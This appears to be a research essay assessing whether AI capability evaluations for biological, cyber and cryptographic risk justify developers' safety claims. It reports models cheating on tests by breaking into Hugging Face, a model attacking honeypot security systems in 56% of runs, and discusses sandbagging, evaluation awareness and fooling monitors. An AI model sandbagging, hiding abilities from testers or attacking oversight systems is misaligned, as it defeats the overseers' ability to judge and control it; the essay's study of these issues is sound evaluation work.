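The ranges matter more than the central estimates. The top of the baseline range, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate with AI help. Much of this uncertainty seems to be about intent, meaning how many capable people would try an attack. The baseline annual risk varies by a factor of 70. The number of capable people varies by a factor of about 18, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by a factor of 4. If those two estimates vary independently, their combined range is roughly a factor of 25, so much of the rest must come from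 intent. Bioterrorism has been so rare that there is little data on this, and better tests of AI models would not help, because they don't measure what people would do. Righetti's estimate of an epidemic's death toll, from 100,000 to 10 million, widens the range of expected harm by a further factor of 100.

The calculation also takes as its input the additional share of people who succeed in a laboratory, which none of the proxies in this section measures. Nobody knows how to convert a score of 57.4% on virology questions into such a share. The closest published measurement is the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Its confidence interval extended to a gain of about 11 percentage points, so it could not rule out an effect as large as the one Righetti assumes, even for the models of mid-2025.

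Righetti's figures are still useful because someone who disagrees with them can see which of the six estimates to dispute. A developer who says the risk is "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Do the tests support the conclusions?

Critics questioned the link between tests and risk well before these models existed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for realistic studies with clear controls to replace assessments that lacked rigour. Developers have since run or funded such studies for known weapons. The criticism still applies to new weapons, since Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help would matter most. The paper also advised concentrating on models built specifically for biology, which is less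 convincing now that a general-purpose model ranks with leading specialists in sequence design.

A more recent critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examines the public evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts, and notes that this evidence depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Because such tests took so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated scores to argue that the released version was similar. The critique traces the newest automated test for the upper threshold to a sequence-design task from May 2026. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 lists a second automated task, but it also concerns biological sequences, not the scientific judgement that the models supposedly lack.

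Anthropic has conceded much of this. Its April card says that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, and that the company's conclusions increasingly rely on subjective judgement. Anthropic is also supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. The criticism matters little for its decisions about known weapons, where it already applies safeguards despite its doubts. It matters much more for new weapons, where Anthropic argues that the model lacks the ability and relies largely on expert opinion as evidence.

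In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that outside evaluators' access varies between developers, and that companies often decide what to test and don't have to act on the findings. SecureBio makes and runs such tests, so it would benefit from the independent evaluations it wants governments to require. The schedule for testing can also be tight. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's misuse tests. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17.

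## Estimating how close a model is to a cyber weapon

Unlike biology tests, cyber tests can come close to the act they stand in for, because evaluators can copy real software onto an isolated machine and see whether a model can break into it. The published tests range from set puzzles to flaws in real software to attacks on whole simulated networks, each closer to a real attack than the last. Even the network tests leave out defenders who are trying to stop the intruder.

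### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In the capture-the-flag challenges that the cyber inability template relies on, the solver succeeds by finding a hidden string. Unlike an attacker facing a defended company, the solver knows that a weakness exists, because somebody put it there, and can fail as often as necessary without anyone noticing.

Scores on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main concern was the models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks practical. He also thought any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily".

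AISI has its own puzzles at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In early 2024 the best models could barely solve the beginners' puzzles, and no model solved an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 76% because the puzzles are different.

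Low scores on easy puzzles used to be decent evidence that a model had little ability to carry out cyberattacks, but developers of the strongest models can no longer make that argument. High scores are harder to interpret, because even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

### Flaws in real software

At the next level, evaluators use programs that people depend on. They ask the model either to find a flaw or to write an exploit for a known one. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to take control of a program or computer. Success is again easy to check, because the exploit either works or doesn't.

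*ExploitGym*, one of the largest tests of this kind, contains 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. It draws 520 from 161 open-source projects, 185 from Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. According to Anthropic, researchers at four universities and institutes built it with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ExploitGym* tests each flaw both with and without the usual software protections.

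GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialized for security work, to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) gives its score as 48.5% and stresses that all figures for this model come from OpenAI's own tests.

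Another test, ExploitBench, should be harder. It leaves more protections on and gives the model less information about the flaw, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Astra still scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions during training (contamination), so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, according to noze.

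The new flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model had memorized. The newer test does distinguish the models much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 11.5% on the replacement, so Astra's score rose from 1.3 times Sol's to 3.4 times. A developer who looked only at the original would have overestimated how well both models could handle unfamiliar flaws and underestimated the difference between them.

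Anthropic saw a bigger jump between two of its own models. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox 147 browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

Testing a model on flaws that nobody has reported is the best protection against contamination, since there is no published answer it could have memorized. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes the discovery of several such flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular reported them all to the software's maintainers. Specialists working with OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected. Astra found unknown flaws in each and combined them into complete attacks. In the test with 20 recent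 flaws, it also found and used two unknown ones, although its task was to exploit those it had been given.

An exploit is only one part of an attack. ExploitGym gives the model a flaw that already has a fix, so the same exploit would fail against an organisation that keeps its software up to date. Even with an exploit for an unknown flaw, an intruder has to get it to the right machine and then move from there to something valuable before anyone reacts.

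### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges test more of that sequence. A range is a simulated network, and the model succeeds if it reaches a set goal, such as taking control of the most sensitive machines. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours.

By autumn 2026 AISI had built Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not plant a route to the goal, although they had done so in The Last Ones. The models received an objective and had to work out whether there was a way in.

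| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Also completed AISI's other range |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
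| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the results for the later version of Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six, but it cannot explain the difference on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on that range, so its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

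These rates probably understate what the models can do. AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. Zorz says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

AISI's technical report lists many ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real target. The software lacked the latest security updates, and an important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines outside them. This weakens the evidence that the models could have got in from outside, but they still had to defeat the protected systems. The lack of employees to deceive and forgotten old systems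 to exploit may have made the range harder than a real target.

The biggest omission is people. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the alerts, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to the intrusion. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose defenders have a chance d of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step of an attack with n steps, and that the steps are independent. Then:

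P(attack completed) = (1 − d)^n

If an intruder must complete 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and has a 2% chance of being stopped at each one, it finishes 52% of the time. If the chance of being stopped is 10%, it finishes 3% of the time. Modest vigilance can therefore defeat a model that never fails on a range without defenders. But this protects a single company better than it protects companies in general, because an intruder with a 3% chance against each of 50 targets has about a 78% chance of getting into at least one. At the median price, 50 runs would cost $8,400. The detection rates are invented, and a real campaign might end the first time somebody noticed it.

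Real defenders vary a great deal. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into both of the organisations they attacked. The water facility quickly isolated the testers. The government organisation failed to act on the security alerts it received, so its defence resembled Zero Energy's.

So the inability argument no longer works for weakly defended networks, and since December it hasn't worked for well-designed but unmonitored ones. The published results don't settle whether it still works for organisations with alert defenders. OpenAI, which has its own evidence, rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cyber, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

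### Tests that wear out

Evaluators have struggled to keep their tests difficult enough for new models. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's earlier tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. The two models had also departed so sharply from previous trends that reliable forecasting became difficult. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

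A test can hide a dangerous jump in capability when models score close to its maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar in early comparisons because both scored near the maximum on the tests used. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a big gap in their ability to develop exploits. Confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview made the model even harder to judge, since some people who doubted its abilities had described an earlier, weaker version.

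The results also don't compare all the leading models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber, and reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every test. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. But AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, and the institute says it expects to test other companies' models later. The 12 successes therefore measure GPT-6.2 Astra's progress but don't show whether Mythos 5.2 is ahead of it or behind.

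### How cyber differs from biology

The first difference is that a computer can check whether an attack worked. In Anthropic's biology trials, people had to grade written plans, and a good plan might still have failed in a laboratory. Running an exploit is itself a practical test. Evaluators can also run the same attack hundreds of times, as Anthropic did with Firefox, at little risk if the test environment is properly isolated.

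An automatic checker that looks only for the right string cannot distinguish a solved puzzle from a stolen answer, so somebody still has to read what the model did. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face partly to get information that would help them cheat. A failed attempt is also as ambiguous in cyber evaluations as it is in biology evaluations.

The second difference is that a model can carry out an entire cyberattack. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and in the trial with 153 novices most people failed at the physical work whether or not they had a model. A cyberattack consists of reading, reasoning and typing commands, all of which a model can do once it has the tools and a connection to the target. The dispute over tacit knowledge matters much less here, because a model that lacks an expert's instincts can try something, see the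 error message and try again.

Third, defenders gain from the same ability. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla identify 271 security flaws in a single version of Firefox before releasing it, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop" that wasted their time. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that Mythos Preview's reports contained fewer hedged findings, and that a working demonstration saved its staff from having to decide whether a flaw was real.

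GPT-6 Cyber's ability to find and exploit software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's figures that the model found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as highly severe, and developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla could fix the Firefox flaws as soon as it received the reports, but known flaws remain dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

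The benefit to defenders therefore depends on timing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners first, which let them look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. That advantage shrinks as similar models spread, and does little for a small company with nobody to install updates. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

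Finally, cyber damage is usually easier to reverse than biological harm. A company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread from person to person. Some cyber damage is permanent, such as the theft of secrets or the death of patients when an attack shuts down a hospital. Still, this difference is a good reason to tolerate more uncertainty about most cyber capabilities than about biological ones, at least where victims could recover.

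### From helping an attacker to being one

For biology, evaluators mostly measure how much a model improves a person's performance. That measure is much less useful when the model can do the job alone, because anyone who can start the model and leave it to work will succeed at least roughly as often as the model does by itself, however little they know.

AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. But if a novice has almost no chance of taking over Zero Energy unaided, and the model does it nearly every time, the model gives the novice close to the largest possible uplift. The novice would need a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, a way to connect it to a target, and less than $200 for a typical run. On CSIS's ladder, expertise is mostly no longer an obstacle, and the main one is now access to the unrestricted model.

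Even a model that always succeeds would not raise the success rate of an expert who can already break into a network, but it may let them run many attacks at once. A trial that compared success rates on a single network would show little uplift and miss the increase in scale. This is why OpenAI's High threshold for cyber mentions bottlenecks rather than novices.

The ability to complete a cyberattack also matters when there is no malicious user. A model that can complete an attack for a criminal can use the same tools to complete one for its own ends, so a single test result raises P(C) for both misuse and misalignment. The two risks are still largely separate in biology, where a misaligned model would need a person to do the physical work.

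The two cases differ in propensity, and a more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra is much better at hacking. That is encouraging about Astra, within the limits of any staged test. It also means that we can't tell from a model's score on an exploit test whether it would use the ability uninvited.

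### Cryptography and the coverage of the tests

Every test described so far involves finding ways around a system's protections, and most assume the mathematics of encryption is sound. In late November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, which would need a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

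The attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

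Other findings are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. *The Record* reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished Anthropic's lattice papers from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of those discoveries, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

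The published test suites do not seem to have covered this ability. When OpenAI explained in September why Astra was Critical for cyber, it cited exploit tests and expert assessments of a browser and an operating system, and did not mention cryptography. The tests Anthropic singled out in its summary of Mythos 5.1's cyber results also concern software flaws. Zorz notes that the models drew on cryptography to solve Zero Energy, but using that knowledge against one company's network is very different from finding a weakness in a method the whole world relies on.

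This is a real example of the problem with premise 2, that evaluators can list the dangerous abilities. The omission did less harm than it might have, since both companies had already restricted their strongest models because they considered them dangerous in cyber. It would have mattered much more to a developer relying on low exploit scores to show that a model was safe. It still had some effect here, because the companies are adding cryptography safeguards only after their models made the discoveries.

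A test for this ability would also be hard to interpret. Evaluators know that a capture-the-flag puzzle has a solution, so a model that doesn't find it has failed. But nobody knows whether a widely used encryption method has an undiscovered weakness. If a model searches for one and finds nothing, it may lack the ability, or the method may be sound. If the model does find one, the test has produced the dangerous knowledge that evaluators meant to warn about.

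Cryptography is also an exception to the rule that cyber damage is easy to reverse. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but replacing an encryption method across the world's computers takes years. Even then, the new method does not protect old messages that somebody has already copied.

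## When a low score can be trusted

A model may fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. It may have had poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which is called sandbagging. A low score therefore supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this. Let m be the test's miss rate, the chance that a model with the ability fails. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails, and that before the test evaluators think the model is as likely to have the ability as to lack it. After a failure, the probability that it has the ability is:

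P(C | fail) = m / (1 + m)

If the miss rate m is 5%, a failed test lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 5%, but if m is 50%, the probability falls only to 33%. If capable models always fail, evaluators learn nothing from a failure. By the probability bound, the risk is no higher than the probability in each case, so a developer who reports a failed test without discussing the miss rate leaves out much of what the failure means.

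### Bringing out full ability

Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, lowers the miss rate. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker they have in mind. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic asked its researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model even with a realistic attacker's resources. The researchers had to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested versions without the safety training that can hide an ability. At a minimum, they would train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

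The software around a model, often called scaffolding, can matter as much as the model, so a low score may not show the model's limit. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of one common software flaw. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

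Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. After ten failures out of ten, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 straight failures. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, so a test with ten attempts would very probably have recorded none.

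Evaluators also need to know why a model failed. Anthropic's 2024 policy calls for them to explain their results and check that a flaw in the test did not cause them. A critic in the discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* doubts that they can, because scientists still don't know why models behave as they do on most tests. The critic is right about full explanations, but evaluators can often tell from a record of the attempt whether the model misunderstood the biology or a tool crashed, which is enough to catch many accidental failures.

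Anthropic conceded in its first policy, in 2023, that nobody could yet establish the true limit of a model's abilities. Good elicitation makes a hidden ability less likely but can't rule one out.

### Ability gained after the test

Evaluators can only test a model with the tools and techniques they have. After release, somebody may write better scaffolding, customers may train the model further through the developer's products, and a thief may do the same with a stolen copy. Models can also learn from the material they work with. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill while working on it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the abilities of a large group of models working together could be hard to predict.

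In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training were worth about as much each year as tripling the computing power used to train it. The policy therefore left some margin for improvements that customers or thieves might make to a model in the months after testing, although Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate.

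### The sixfold buffer

Developers allow for such gains with a safety margin, a gap between the capability level at which a test triggers and the level at which the model would be dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured this margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would have taken to build an equally capable model without any improvements in method. The company aimed to set its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger, and it promised to test again after every fourfold increase.

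In the worst case, a model would score just below the alarm level and then grow almost fourfold in effective compute before the next test. It would still be short of the danger level by a factor of about 1.5 (6 divided by 4), and that margin had to cover any gains from better tools and techniques. At Anthropic's later estimate of a tripling each year, such gains multiply effective compute by about 1.3 in three months, which is within the margin, and by about 1.7 in six months, which exceeds it. The 2023 policy did require new tests every three months to catch these gains. This rough calculation suggests that the buffer left little room for error, even in theory.

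In practice, nobody could measure the sixfold buffer. To show that a model is six times below the danger level, evaluators must predict how a model with six times the effective compute would score, and they have no reliable way to do so. When Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

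Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that evaluators match the efforts of likely attackers and informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. The critic of the 2024 policy complained that the trigger for stronger safeguards now depended on "some opaque internal process", but conceded that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either.

Anthropic was right to drop a number it could not measure, but outsiders no longer know how wide the margin is supposed to be. Publishing the forecasts in advance would help, since anyone could later compare them with the scores.

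*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests another replacement. Developers would commit in advance to several warning levels below a threshold, each of which triggers some escalation. The abilities a model already has would then count towards escalation, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing, whereas with a single threshold, one missing ability is a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow a similar idea. Someone still has to choose the levels, but nobody has to convert a test score into a multiple of computing power.

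### When every model passes

A safety margin is useful only while models still score below it. A test is saturated once every new model scores near the maximum. Such a test can't help show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because that argument depends on the model failing the test. It also doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

Models can saturate a test quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, models reached human level within a year on GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers released the biology test LAB-Bench in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

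Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Transformer around the start of 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was about right for known biological weapons. That May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the capability. Inability arguments for cyber capabilities held until 2026, and Anthropic still relies on one for new biological weapons.

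Developers can write harder tests, and they do. But the replacements tend to be slower and smaller, and they depend more on people's opinions.

### METR's review of a saturated case

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research as "very low". The concern is that models able to do research alone could advance weapons or AI faster than anyone could respond. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the argument behind that rating.

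The models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people initially chose a different one. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

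METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The bigger problem is that someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would both have chosen the lowest option. Even if everyone had chosen it, P(C) could still have been nearly one half. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage.

The framing may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and it labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR classed the framing, the follow-up conversations and the small sample as minor issues, and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It was more worried about whether staff could answer accurately,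 because its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates.

METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. First, Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it expected models to automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly.

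METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the rating because its own tests showed the model's limits and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

The months of public use are good evidence, but they come too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model. They would also be less reassuring about biological weapons, because the first credible sign of the capability might be an attack.

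During the review, Anthropic answered METR's questions with further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found that this made the risk look lower. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the public report by disclosing that one person had never directly answered and by adding "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another that anticipated these corrections. The corrections settled one significant issue and one minor one, but they did not change the survey or METR's verdict on the evidence. Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future reviews, and made no redactions.

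By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which found "noticeably less conviction" in the company's rating of this risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

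METR's point about acceleration became relevant in November, when Mowshowitz cited a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably part of the reason. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate does not settle whether it had, because the policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the rate of progress. But the estimate shows that research can speed up a lot before AI replaces all the researchers.

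### The circularity objection

Sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, is a deeper problem than the accidental failures discussed so far. Developers measure capability first so that they can postpone judging a model's intentions. But if the model might be sandbagging, reading its low score as inability means assuming that it was not hiding its ability, which is already a judgement about its intentions.

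The miss rate makes this explicit. Let a be the chance that a capable model fails by accident, and s the chance that it fails deliberately when it would otherwise have passed. Then:

m = a + (1 − a)s

Suppose a is 5%. If s is zero, a failed test lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 5%. If s is 20%, m rises to 24% and the probability falls only to 19%. The cap on the risk is about four times as high because of a guess about the model's intentions. More attempts and better tools reduce a, but they may not reduce s.

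A model that hides a dangerous ability from its developer is probably more likely than most to use it badly, so P(H | C) is likely to be highest among the sandbagging models that such a test misses.

Anthropic's February report shows how the reasoning can become circular. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work, relying partly on an assessment of the model's behaviour. It argued that this assessment could be trusted because the model was unable to undermine it. That argument cited the model's limited abilities, but sandbagging could have distorted the measurements of those abilities, and whether it did depends partly on how the model behaves. Anthropic recognised this problem and devoted a section to sandbagging. It also cited the model's continuity with earlier models as evidence against deception. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)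 found the evidence generally clear but judged several of the supporting claims weak.

Capability tests are useful even though trusting a low score requires an assumption about the model's intentions. The developer only has to believe that the model did not deliberately fail that test, which is a much narrower claim than that the model is harmless. Sandbagging can't produce a falsely high score, so a high score can still show that a model is dangerous.

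The objection that a model might hide an ability also matters less for misuse, because a criminal can't use an ability that the model withholds from everyone. It still matters if someone steals the model and manages to train away its reluctance, or if the model holds back only when it recognises a test.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

That last exception depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have reported more of it in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 covers "verbalized grader awareness", meaning signs in what the model writes that it knows it is being graded. A count of these signs would not include cases where the model noticed but didn't say so.

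In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It expects to keep meeting that standard but will not guarantee it, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also says that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers should consider whether the models have manipulated much of the key evidence.

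Other findings are more reassuring. Anthropic judged in February that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models. But those monitors watch a model at work, and deliberately scoring low on an evaluation might be easier.

These findings show that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is one of two conditions for sandbagging. The other is a motive to fail, and there is much less evidence about that. None of the findings shows a model deliberately failing a test of weapons capability.

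### Where the replies stop working

The usual reply to the circularity objection is that a weak model also hides its abilities poorly. To sandbag successfully, it would have to recognise the test, work out which answers matter, and fail believably and consistently across many tasks. A model too weak to help with a weapon is probably too weak to do this. If so, evaluators could start by trusting the low scores of a clearly weak model, then check each new model against the one before.

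This argument was a good one for the models of 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve, because skill at hiding abilities and skill at weapons work need not grow at the same rate. Giving a wrong answer is easier than giving a right one, so a model might learn to fail convincingly before it could do the dangerous task from start to finish. Evaluators can test for skill at hiding, but a model could deliberately do badly on that test too. Comparing each model with the previous one works only if the difference in ability between them is small. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that a misaligned future model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities under certain kinds of testing.

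Training on examples, the gold standard for showing inability, can also expose sandbagging. If a model's score rises sharply after very little training, it probably had the ability already. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws. It fails when no examples exist, because the model can do something that no person can or has found a threat that nobody has thought of. The method is therefore poorly suited to new biological weapons, where Anthropic still relies most on inability.

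Ordinary use provides another check on a low score. Customers and developers try to get the best out of models every day, so someone would notice if a model programmed very well at work but badly in a test. This check is useful for cyber capabilities, which overlap heavily with everyday programming. It is much less useful for dangerous biology, because few legitimate users ask for it and safeguards block most of those who do.

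### Sudden jumps

Even an honest, well-elicited score describes only one model at one time. Such scores can give advance warning only if ability rises gradually enough for developers to notice a model nearing a dangerous threshold. In November 2026, Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the modest improvement in Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for new biological weapons. But he expected some later model to bring a step change, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

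The results he quotes help to explain why. In exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". If poor judgement is keeping feasibility low, scores could stay low for several generations of models and then rise quickly once judgement improves, with little warning from the trend in past scores.

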